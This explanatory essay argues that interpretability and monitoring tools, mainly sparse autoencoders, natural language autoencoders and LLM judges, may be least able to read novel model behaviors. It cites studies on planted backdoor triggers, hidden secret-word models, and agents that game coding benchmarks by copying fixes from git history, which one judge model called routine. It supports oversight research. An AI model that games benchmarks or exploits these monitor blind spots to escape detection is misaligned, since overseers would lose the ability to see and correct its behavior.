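# Why novel model behaviors may be the least legible to oversight tools

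## The claim, its terms and the argument behind it

Oversight tools are methods for finding out what an AI model does or why it does it. Some examine a model's internal computations, while others test its outputs or use a second model to watch it. People need these tools because designers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, a point Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals.

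People build nearly all of these tools by fitting them to something they already have, such as a body of text, a list of known faults or a set of concepts they can name. The tools may therefore be worst at showing new model behavior, because the fitting never covered it. Some researchers expect the reverse, that new behavior is unusually easy to spot because nothing in the tool matches it.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a small example of the worry. SWE-bench is a benchmark that asks AI agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) to repair known bugs in real software. Some agents ran git log, the command that lists a project's past changes, found the correct fix in the history and copied it. The researchers showed one such command to a language model acting as a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether the behavior looked suspicious. The judge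 said no, calling it "a routine investigation step". When the researchers asked again with a description of the exploit, the judge flagged the command.

This example involves only one command and one judge, and the researchers do not claim that judges will stay this unreliable. The first answer was reasonable, since programmers run git log all the time and it correctly described what the command usually means. But it didn't mention the unusual meaning until someone who already knew about the exploit supplied it.

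### What counts as new

A behavior can be novel in three senses: it may be rare in the data used to fit the oversight tool, absent from an earlier version of the model, or something the testers had not thought of.

A behavior is often novel in one of these senses but not in the others. The git log exploit worked because testers had accidentally left the fixes in the project's history. They had not anticipated it, but the command itself is ordinary. Testers do expect a chat model to refuse to help build a bomb, but such requests are scarce in web text, so a tool fitted to web text was fitted to few examples of them. When a developer trains a model to conceal a secret word, the model does something its predecessor did not, even if the word is a common one such as "moon". The remedies also differ, since more data helps with rare behaviors but does not help a tester who asked the wrong question.

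How hard a new behavior is to catch also depends on the concepts it involves. Hiding the word "moon" is a new behavior that involves a familiar concept, so a tool that can recognize talk of the moon has some chance of catching it. A behavior that depends on a concept the tool has no entry or word for is harder to catch.

### What the tools look at

A language model takes in text as small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Qwen3.6-27B, a model used in several recent experiments, the list has 5,120 entries. Many properties of the text, or of the model's own processing, correspond to directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that can be present more or less strongly. Single entries seldom mean much alone. A property that the activations represent is called a feature.

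A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the typical setup used in *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), an encoder scores 65,536 dictionary entries, called latents, for each activation x and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. A decoder adds up the directions belonging to those 100 to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². People then interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction leaves out.

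After a model's first round of training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some of them. Researchers also use fine-tuning to create model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known unusual behavior to test whether a tool can find it.

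In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) planted 48 small behaviors of this kind in Qwen3.6-27B. Each made the model produce a fixed payload of words after a trigger. For instance, the model produced "rage, hate, destroy" after a sentence ending in "Norway". The trigger was a common word for 32 of the behaviors and a three-digit code, such as 864, for the other 16. All the pairings were new to the model. The researchers had built a tool that takes a direction inside the model and writes text meant to activate it as strongly as possible. When given the direction that detects the trigger, the tool named the common word in 69% of samples and the code in none.

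The 69% is an upper limit, because each direction can point either way and the researchers kept whichever way worked better. Counting both gives 35%. The comparison also does not isolate unfamiliarity, since the tool does badly on number formats generally, which makes a three-digit code more an awkward concept than a new one. Even so, the tool could recover only the triggers with everyday meanings.

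### Missed, misdescribed, flagged

An oversight tool can miss a novel behavior, misdescribe it as something familiar, or flag it as unusual without necessarily identifying it. A behavior is legible only if the tool both detects it and describes it correctly, and a flag alone meets only the first condition.

Misdescription is the most awkward outcome because it looks like success. The judge misdescribed the git log command. One of the 48 planted behaviors had the trigger "satchel" and the payload "glacier, tundra, permafrost". The tool wrote fluent text about panels containing buttons for the trigger direction, and about acid and soil for the payload direction. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues examined the ordinary features their tool could not activate, they found it was producing "coherent text about something adjacent".

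Comparing repeated samples would give a careful user some warning of failure. Samples for a failed feature resembled each other slightly less than samples for a successful one (a median similarity of 0.77 against 0.80), but a gap that small is hard to act on. A better check, which isn't possible with an ordinary verbal description, is to run the tool's text back through the model and measure whether the direction responds. This check is enough to identify failures for ordinary features, but it was not enough for the payload directions. The tool's texts named the right payload 85% of the time for common-word triggers, yet they matched the direction no more closely than the best ordinary text matches a random direction.

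### The average-error argument

The general reason to expect failures on new things lies in the way people fit the tools. Write e(x) for a tool's error on an input x, on a scale where 0 is a perfect account and 1 is total failure. Training minimizes the average of e(x) over some distribution of inputs. Now pick out any region of that distribution, and let w be its weight, meaning the share of inputs that fall inside it. The average splits into two parts:

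average error = (1 − w) × (average error outside the region) + w × (average error inside it)

Suppose the error outside the region is 0.01 and the region holds one input in a hundred thousand, so w = 0.00001. If the tool fails totally on every input in the region, the failure adds 0.00001 × 1 to the average error, which is a thousandth of 0.01. The average rises from 0.01 to about 0.01001, and a tester who rounds to three decimal places sees no change. Training also provides little pressure to correct the failure, since reducing the error elsewhere by a thousandth lowers the average just as much. More generally, an average error of 0.01 rules out total failure only on regions that make up more than 1% of the data.

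A weight of 0.00001 is not far-fetched. A tool fitted to 400 million tokens would have 4,000 of them in such a region.

When the weight is zero, meaning that a region occurs in use but never in the training data, no amount of training helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two worlds that agree everywhere outside the region but have opposite right answers inside it. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any learner ends up with the same predictor in both, and in at least one of them that predictor is wrong on half the region or more. The proof assumes that nothing ties the right answers inside the region to those outside. Much of the disagreement about novelty is about whether that assumption holds for real models.

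The argument also applies to natural language autoencoders, which have no dictionary. One network turns an activation into an English description, and a second network rebuilds the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training again minimizes the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Researchers report performance as the share of variation that the reconstructions capture. Training also penalizes the first network for departing from its initial writing style. An activation unlike the rest has little effect on either training or the reported performance.

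Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in practice in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two sparse autoencoders on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings but different data. One used the Pile, a large text collection made up mostly of web pages, and the other used a million chatbot conversations. The web-text autoencoder scored fairly well on conversations. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with that autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 95% of its predictive performance, compared with 96% for the chat version. The web-text autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, and the chat version explained 81%.

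The researchers then tested refusal, using a direction that earlier work had found to govern whether such models refuse. They computed it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. Of the three web-text latents that contributed most, one fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers suspect that harmful requests were too rare in the Pile for the dictionary to learn a dedicated latent for them. As the arithmetic predicts, the two dictionaries had nearly equal averages but differed widely on something rare and important. The researchers trained only one dictionary per dataset, on a very small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

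Simplified versions of a model can fail in the same way even when they don't use a dictionary. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets, then compressed part of each model's attention mechanism to as few as four dimensions. The compressed version made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but diverged considerably on unfamiliar ones, which the original still answered almost perfectly. Anyone who studied only the compressed version would have underestimated the model. Another simplification overstated the model's ability on very deep nesting, which it handled slightly better than the model itself.

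However, rarity does not always cause failures through averaging. The text-writing tool of De Schamphelaere and colleagues activated 88% of a random sample of features at least once in eight tries. The rate was 42% for the tenth of features that fire least often in ordinary text, 74% for the next tenth and between 91% and 98% for each of the others. Yet the features it failed to activate had many examples, firing a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens. When the researchers trained the tool further on text that activates these features, it gained 26 features and lost 304. They conclude that a feature's direction alone does not carry enough information about the context in which such a feature fires. If so, giving rare cases more weight would not be enough.

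Checking for a list of known faults doesn't involve minimizing an average, but any fault missing from the list effectively gets a weight of zero. Lengthening the list can also make detection worse. Zhong and colleagues added six worked examples of cheating to a general instruction telling judges to look for it. The weakest judge improved, but a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, went from catching 86% of cheating to 58% at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have anchored it to the patterns they described.

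### The case that novelty stands out

The worked numbers also support the opposite conclusion. A new input with an error of 1 fits a hundred times worse than a typical input with an error of 0.01. This barely changes the average, but anyone who checks the errors one input at a time would easily notice it. On this view, a tool's failure to account for something serves as a warning.

Work on images gives the idea some support. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the activations used by PatchCore, an existing detector of unusual images. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous image above a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. Across 40 image categories, the detector scored 0.872 with the full activations, 0.837 with only the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and 0.870 with only the residual,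 which is the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The residual was therefore almost as useful for detection as the full activations. The reconstruction also did well, so the anomalies were largely detectable from features the autoencoder had learned. A residual can also show that an image is unusual without describing what is unusual about it.

The alarm works only if ordinary inputs seldom fit badly and the new input does. If one ordinary input in a thousand fits as badly as the new behavior, and the new behavior makes up one input in a hundred thousand, reviewers will see about a hundred false alarms for every true one. And if the tool reconstructs the new input well from familiar pieces, the residual will be too small to raise an alarm, and the misdescription will go unnoticed.

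Another approach is to compare behavior across models and benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues argue that bad behavior is often "distinctive", meaning that only one model does it, or that a model does it on only one benchmark. Their program groups similar actions and highlights the groups that one model produces more than the rest, without a list of faults to check against. On a coding benchmark called Commit0, it highlighted a cluster of commands that searched a project's history. The researchers inspected the cluster and found agents copying the code they were supposed to write, which nobody had reported before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The method is less effective when every model misbehaves equally, and a behavior that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

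The most serious challenge to the worry is that, contrary to Zhao's assumption, the new may be tied to the old, because models may build new behavior from parts they already have. Galichin and colleagues tested this on six pairs of base and chat models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the base models and web text, then applied them to the chat models and chat data. The unexplained variance rose by only 7–8%. In one model, they also picked out the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests after fine-tuning and built an approximate refusal direction from them. Removing that direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts more than it creates new ones.

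That is good evidence that old parts carry much of a new behavior, but weaker evidence that a person could identify the behavior from those parts. The approximate direction had a similarity of 0.51 to the true one, where 1 would be identical, and the best single latent had a similarity of only 0.10. The 7–8% is also an average, so a total failure on something small could go unnoticed.

Tools that describe activations in words have also worked on fine-tuned models they were never fitted to. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Descriptions from a tool fitted to the original model stated the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language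 Autoencoders*, described the difference between such models and their originals, and recovered the word for most of them. The secret words in the twelve-model test were "moon", "ship" and "snow", which were familiar concepts even though the behavior was new to the tool. These successes therefore fit the idea that tools can read the old parts of a new behavior, but they leave open what happens when the behavior isn't centered on a familiar word.

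### Testing a tool on known cases

The claim is hard to settle by measuring how often each tool catches new behavior, because scoring a tool requires knowing the right answer. This restricts the test to behaviors that somebody already knows about.

Even the careful evaluation in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scores its tool on three attributes of a text that the testers chose in advance. A model probably uses these attributes in prediction but would not normally mention them, and they include the native language of an essay's writer. To confirm that the model would not simply give the answer when asked, the researchers asked in 32 phrasings. The scores are informative about those three attributes.

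Model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviors, widen the range of cases for testing oversight tools, but only to behaviors that people have already thought of. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator examines such models without knowing what was planted. A sparse autoencoder helped it identify a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, but for another behavior, no tool that reads a model's internals helped.

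Suppose a tool catches nine in ten of the behaviors that people have thought of and one in ten of those they have not. A test set drawn from the behaviors people have thought of would show a 90% hit rate, and would still show 90% if the tool caught none of the others or all of them. This is the same problem as Zhao's region of zero weight, but in the test set instead of the training data. To expect the same rate on unknown behaviors, one needs a separate reason to think that they resemble the known ones.

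Real discoveries do not establish the hit rate either, because calculating it also requires a count of the misses. The copying on Commit0 was a real exploit that the benchmark's designers had not anticipated, but nobody knows how many other exploits are among the roughly 18,500 actions that Zhong and colleagues compared.

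## How sparse autoencoders pass over rare features

Researchers can partly predict what a sparse autoencoder will miss, which nobody can do for most oversight tools. The training objective is simple enough that they can work out roughly which features will get their own latent, and they have compared this prediction with what they found in a large commercial model. The prediction concerns one kind of novelty, features that are rare in the data used to train the autoencoder.

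### What the training rewards

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a standard version of the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. For each activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every latent i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is the latent's encoder direction and b_i is an adjustable offset. The product e_i · x measures how strongly x points along that direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents end up at exactly zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' output directions d_i, weighted by these strengths, and a constant vector c:

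x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all these quantities to reduce the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of weakly active latents, which nobody could interpret. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by ‖d_i‖, the length of its output direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the description sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Other designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents. Galichin and colleagues, for example, used a setup with 100.

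The loss does not measure what a feature means or whether it is dangerous. A latent lowers the loss only by improving reconstruction on inputs where its feature is present.

### Which features get a latent

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how training distributes a limited number of latents among features. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features, that each latent responds to only one feature, and that the features are at right angles to one another. The total squared error and the sparsity penalty are then each a sum of separate terms for each feature.

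Let p_i be the share of activations in which feature i is present, n_i the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i(n_i) the loss that remains on that feature when it occurs. The average loss is

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

where N is the size of the dictionary. Training looks for the assignment that makes this sum smallest.

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present with a magnitude of 1. If the dictionary has no latent for the feature, the loss is 1 each time it occurs. One latent removes this reconstruction error and leaves only the penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the probability that feature i occurs. Since 1 − λ is the same for every feature, a dictionary of N latents has the lowest expected loss when it has one latent for each of the N most frequent features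 and none for the rest.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and three features appear in one activation in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, respectively. With two latents, the loss is lowest, at 0.00111, when they cover the two most common features. Moving the second latent to the rarest feature would raise the loss to about 0.0020. Adding a third latent for the rarest feature would lower it from 0.00111 to 0.00110, an improvement of less than 1%.

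To describe realistic dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which provides artificial activations for testing autoencoders, also uses a power law by default because the frequencies of concepts in natural data tend to follow one. Under this assumption, the loss falls as N^−α, where N is the number of latents. If α is 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as many latents, and all the added latents go to features rarer than those already covered.

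Whether a feature gets a latent depends on its magnitude as well as its frequency, because the error is squared. Suppose feature i appears with probability p_i and magnitude m_i, and the penalty adds λ for each active latent. Giving the feature a latent then reduces the expected loss by p_i(m_i² − λ). For a feature that occurs once in 50,000 activations with a magnitude of 10, the reduction is about 0.002, roughly twice that for a feature that occurs once in 1,000 activations with a magnitude of 1. A strong rare feature can therefore get a latent before a weak common one. If m_i² is below λ, a latent for the feature increases the loss, however often the feature occurs.

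Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe a similar effect in BatchTopK, a design that keeps the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs. They call it an "activation lottery", in which rare but extreme values displace weaker, steadier ones. On a small language model, selecting only from latents with high overall activity in the batch produced a dictionary with two to three times the share of frequently active latents. They had not yet confirmed the explanation on artificial data with known features, because their variants trained poorly on it.

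Magnitude can also distort explained variance, the score people use to judge a dictionary. Some models produce a few very large activation values that put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a dictionary for such a model can explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error on the remaining content fell by up to 33.9%.

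The allocation model describes the best possible dictionary, and real training often falls short of it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and fitted dictionaries with 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. The features' frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

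Rarity does not explain all of these losses. In a test where every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered 3. TopK's losses in the first test therefore seem to come from unequal frequencies, but the other designs have some further problem.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features, so a feature missing from one may appear in another.

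### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency in a model then in use. Anthropic has long since replaced it, so the exact figures are out of date, but they show the size of the problem. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer.

Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the gap. To search for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a prompt that named it and took the five most active latents. Claude wrote a description of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. This search would have missed a borough's latent that ranked sixth or lower, so the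 true share may be somewhat higher.

They then took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had their own latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was similar across the categories, slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

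The researchers counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones and a threshold of roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The smallest dictionary had about 1 million live latents. Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore lowered the threshold only by a factor of about 12.

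The definition of "dead" may include latents for rare features. If a concept's occurrences are independent and average one per 12 million tokens, a working latent for it has about a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million. Discarding dead latents after such a test could remove some of the rarest features in the dictionary.

Concepts below the threshold may lack a latent because they appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text or because Claude itself represents them weakly. Templeton and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations because concepts that were rare in the dictionary's training text were usually also rare in Claude's, which closely resembled it.

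A similar failure turned up in a much smaller study of images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which matched latents to labeled features of birds. Very few of the photographs showed a bird with purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed one. The paper's explanation is that the autoencoder had too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

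The threshold gives a rough idea of how large a dictionary must be to capture a very rare concept. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one dedicated to it, more than 80 times as many as their largest had. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total would be nearly 3 billion.

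Each latent needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction, each with as many entries as the activation, which has 5,120 in Qwen3.6-27B. A billion latents would therefore take about 10 trillion numbers for just one layer, nearly 400 times as many as the whole model contains. Collecting a thousand examples of the concept would also take about a trillion tokens. Korznikov and colleagues trained their language-model dictionaries on 500 million tokens, which would contain half an example on average.

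Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They estimated that finding them all with their methods would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude.

### When several latents express one concept

A concept without its own latent may still be visible through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together specify New York City. The billion-latent estimate applies only to a latent that represents the concept by itself.

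This is a strong reply, because many rare things are unusual combinations of common ones. It also fits the finding by Galichin and colleagues that latents from a base model can approximate a chat model's refusal direction. But it only covers what information the reconstruction contains, and an overseer also has to notice that information.

In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, but these can form up to about 45,000 pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. Combinations are therefore more useful for confirming a guess than for revealing something nobody had guessed. Someone who already suspects that the model is representing New York City can check for the two relevant latents, which would otherwise look unremarkable among a few hundred others.

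Training also penalizes long combinations of latents. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, a feature that needs 32 latents adds 32 times as much as a feature with its own latent, unless those latents are already active for other reasons. When this penalty exceeds the error that the combination would remove, the loss is lower if the reconstruction omits the feature. A combination this long is realistic, since Kissane and colleagues needed more than 32 web-text latents for the refusal direction.

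### Common features that absorb many latents

So far each feature has needed at most one latent, but some features, such as a position on a circle, have several dimensions. Researchers call these feature manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. A single circle could use dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

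This changes the allocation, because another latent for a very common manifold may now save more than the first latent for a rare feature. Suppose the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. The outcome depends on β and on α, the number that sets how quickly features become rarer down the ranking:

- If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary.
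- If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features found per latent shrinks toward zero.

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger covers only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features a dictionary covers. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was a manifold, every other feature needed one latent, and α was 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

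The n-th latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about p_1 β n^−(1+β), while a latent for the feature at rank i reduces it by about p_1 i^−1.5. If β is 0.05, the two reductions are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the other features have about 3 million.

The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody has measured the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real manifolds. It offers two rough guesses at α. One, 0.07 to 0.34, is based on how language models' abilities grow with size. The other, 0.5 to 0.7, comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The second guess is doubtful because the measured frequencies fell as rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74. The paper defines that exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α negative and outside the range its model covers.

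The evidence on β is mixed but mostly reassuring. Autoencoders trained on artificial hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem. But the feature in those data always had the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary, as it seems to in real models, the loss leveled off after about two latents per dimension. They consider this result probably the strongest argument against the worry.

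They also looked for direct signs of crowding. If thousands of latents covered one manifold, many of their directions would be nearly parallel. Few were in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. One dictionary with 262,000 latents had a small group of nearly parallel latents, but they were all dead. In an older image model, a larger share of latents were nearly parallel to another latent, but these may just have been duplicates.

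The dictionaries trained on Claude show a milder version of the same trade-off. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, which the middle one divided into two and the largest into eleven narrower ones. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so some of their additional latents captured something it had lacked.

Real dictionaries depart from the allocation model in other ways, such as feature absorption. This happens when a specific latent takes over part of the role of a more general one, so the general latent fails to activate where it should.

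### What larger dictionaries leave behind

If a dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's contribution to the activation should be in the residual. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined residuals from public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations.

One study tested how well a linear function of the original activation could predict the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If a feature has its own direction but the dictionary hasn't learned it, a linear function that picks out that direction should recover it. Errors that the autoencoder makes in estimating the features it has learned should be harder to recover this way.

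Linear prediction accounted for about half of the residual overall, with a range of 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Much of the residual therefore looks like features that the dictionary has not learned. Linear prediction worked even better for the residual's size, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared length in most cases.

Larger dictionaries fix part of the problem. As the dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the residual shrank, as expected if they were picking up more features. The rest of the residual fell somewhat in some layers, but in the middle layers it stayed roughly constant even as the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude. Small and large dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

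The constant, nonlinear part may be less worrying, because Engels and colleagues suspect that it consists mostly of errors the autoencoder introduces and contains fewer missing features than the linear part. When they trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. But leaving out the nonlinear part still harms the model's predictions, since restoring either part improved them roughly in proportion to the part's size.

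These results also suggest that an alarm based on large residuals could miss weak new features. The dictionaries for Claude explained at least 65% of the variance, so ordinary text could leave up to 35% in the residual. Suppose a typical activation has a squared length of 100 and its residual has a squared length of 30. If the dictionary completely misses a new feature of magnitude 1 at right angles to everything else, the residual's squared length rises only to 31, a change that ordinary variation could easily hide. A feature of magnitude 10 would add 100 and be obvious. Subtracting the predicted size of the residual would remove much of the ordinary variation, but Engels and colleagues did not test whether this would expose unfamiliar features.

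### Dictionaries for a chosen domain

Researchers can make a rare feature more common in the dictionary's training data instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, but always within a subject that makes up one ten-thousandth of that text. In a collection restricted to that subject, the concept appears once in 100,000 tokens. Going by the threshold found in Claude, a dictionary with a million live latents would very probably include a feature for the concept.

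In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small set of example texts, used a search model to find similar passages in a large general collection, and continued training an existing sparse autoencoder on those passages. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. The resulting autoencoder had latents associated with many more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on the whole collection.

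They also changed the training objective to give more weight to the worst errors. For N inputs with losses L_1 to L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t L_i)]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If 999 of a thousand inputs have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 1, the ordinary average is about 0.011, only about 0.001 higher than it would be without the failure. With t at 20, the tilted loss is about 0.65, and fixing the one failure would bring it down to 0.01.

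In a test on a very small language model, tilting reduced the errors on rare words and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. Its benefit is limited because the formula applies to one training batch at a time. With batches of about 4,000 tokens, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would be in one batch out of 250,000. Tilting can give a rare example more weight only if the batch contains one, so researchers still need to search for relevant text.

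Muhamed and colleagues measured the practical benefit by trying to remove a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for its use of gender and tested it on men and women in both professions. The specialized dictionary, built with the ordinary average loss, started from five example biographies. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

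| Dictionary | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to an eighth of its size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The unmodified classifier scored 24.4%. With full-sized dictionaries, specialization gave a gain of 12.5 percentage points, which almost disappeared after retraining. The researchers also used smaller dictionaries to imitate a general dictionary that lacks important features. With these, the gain was large and lasted after retraining, which supports the idea that specialization helps most where coverage is poor. But the researchers knew that gender was the problem and used gender labels to choose which latents to remove, so the experiment measures how well the dictionary helps correct a known fault.

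In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and explained 15–20% more of the variance in medical text than Gemma Scope did. Their latents responded to subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, while example latents from the general dictionary responded to the word "often" and to the articles "a" and "an".

However, specializing a dictionary can create new gaps. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) retrained a general dictionary on United Nations debates. Explained variance rose to 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general text. As an alternative, they kept the original dictionary unchanged and trained a small second one to predict the first one's reconstruction error in the new domain. With 1,024 additional latents, explained variance rose from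 69% to 77% on the debates and from 46% to 73% on Russian text, with almost no change on general text.

All these methods require someone to choose the domain first, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the initial examples. Choosing a domain sacrifices part of the appeal of a general dictionary, which doesn't require anyone to list the concepts in advance. When Templeton and colleagues examined a case of deception by Claude, they found an active latent for internal conflict that they might not have predicted, and *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns of this kind. A specialized dictionary can reach much rarer features, but it needs examples from the right subject, and there are none for a behavior that nobody has anticipated.

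## What interpretability tools report on unfamiliar activations

A sparse autoencoder's output looks ordinary even when the activation it receives is unlike any in its training data. It can use only the latents it already has, and people labeled those by looking at ordinary text. A reader therefore sees familiar labels for new content that activates existing latents, and misses new content that ends up in the residual, the part of the activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

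*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a way to predict which of these will happen. It works out what must be true of an optimal dictionary, meaning one where no small change could lower the training loss.

### Labradors and dogs

Suppose one latent responds to dogs and a second adds whatever is specific to labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so the second latent is never active without the first. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain such a pair. If the two directions are at an angle θ, and both latents are off on at least one token, the condition is

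1 − cos θ ≤ max (z / z̄)

Here z is the strength of the labrador latent and z̄ is its average over all tokens. The maximum covers only the tokens where the dog latent is off. The labrador latent is also off on all of those tokens, so the right side is 0. The inequality then holds only if cos θ is 1, which would make the two directions identical.

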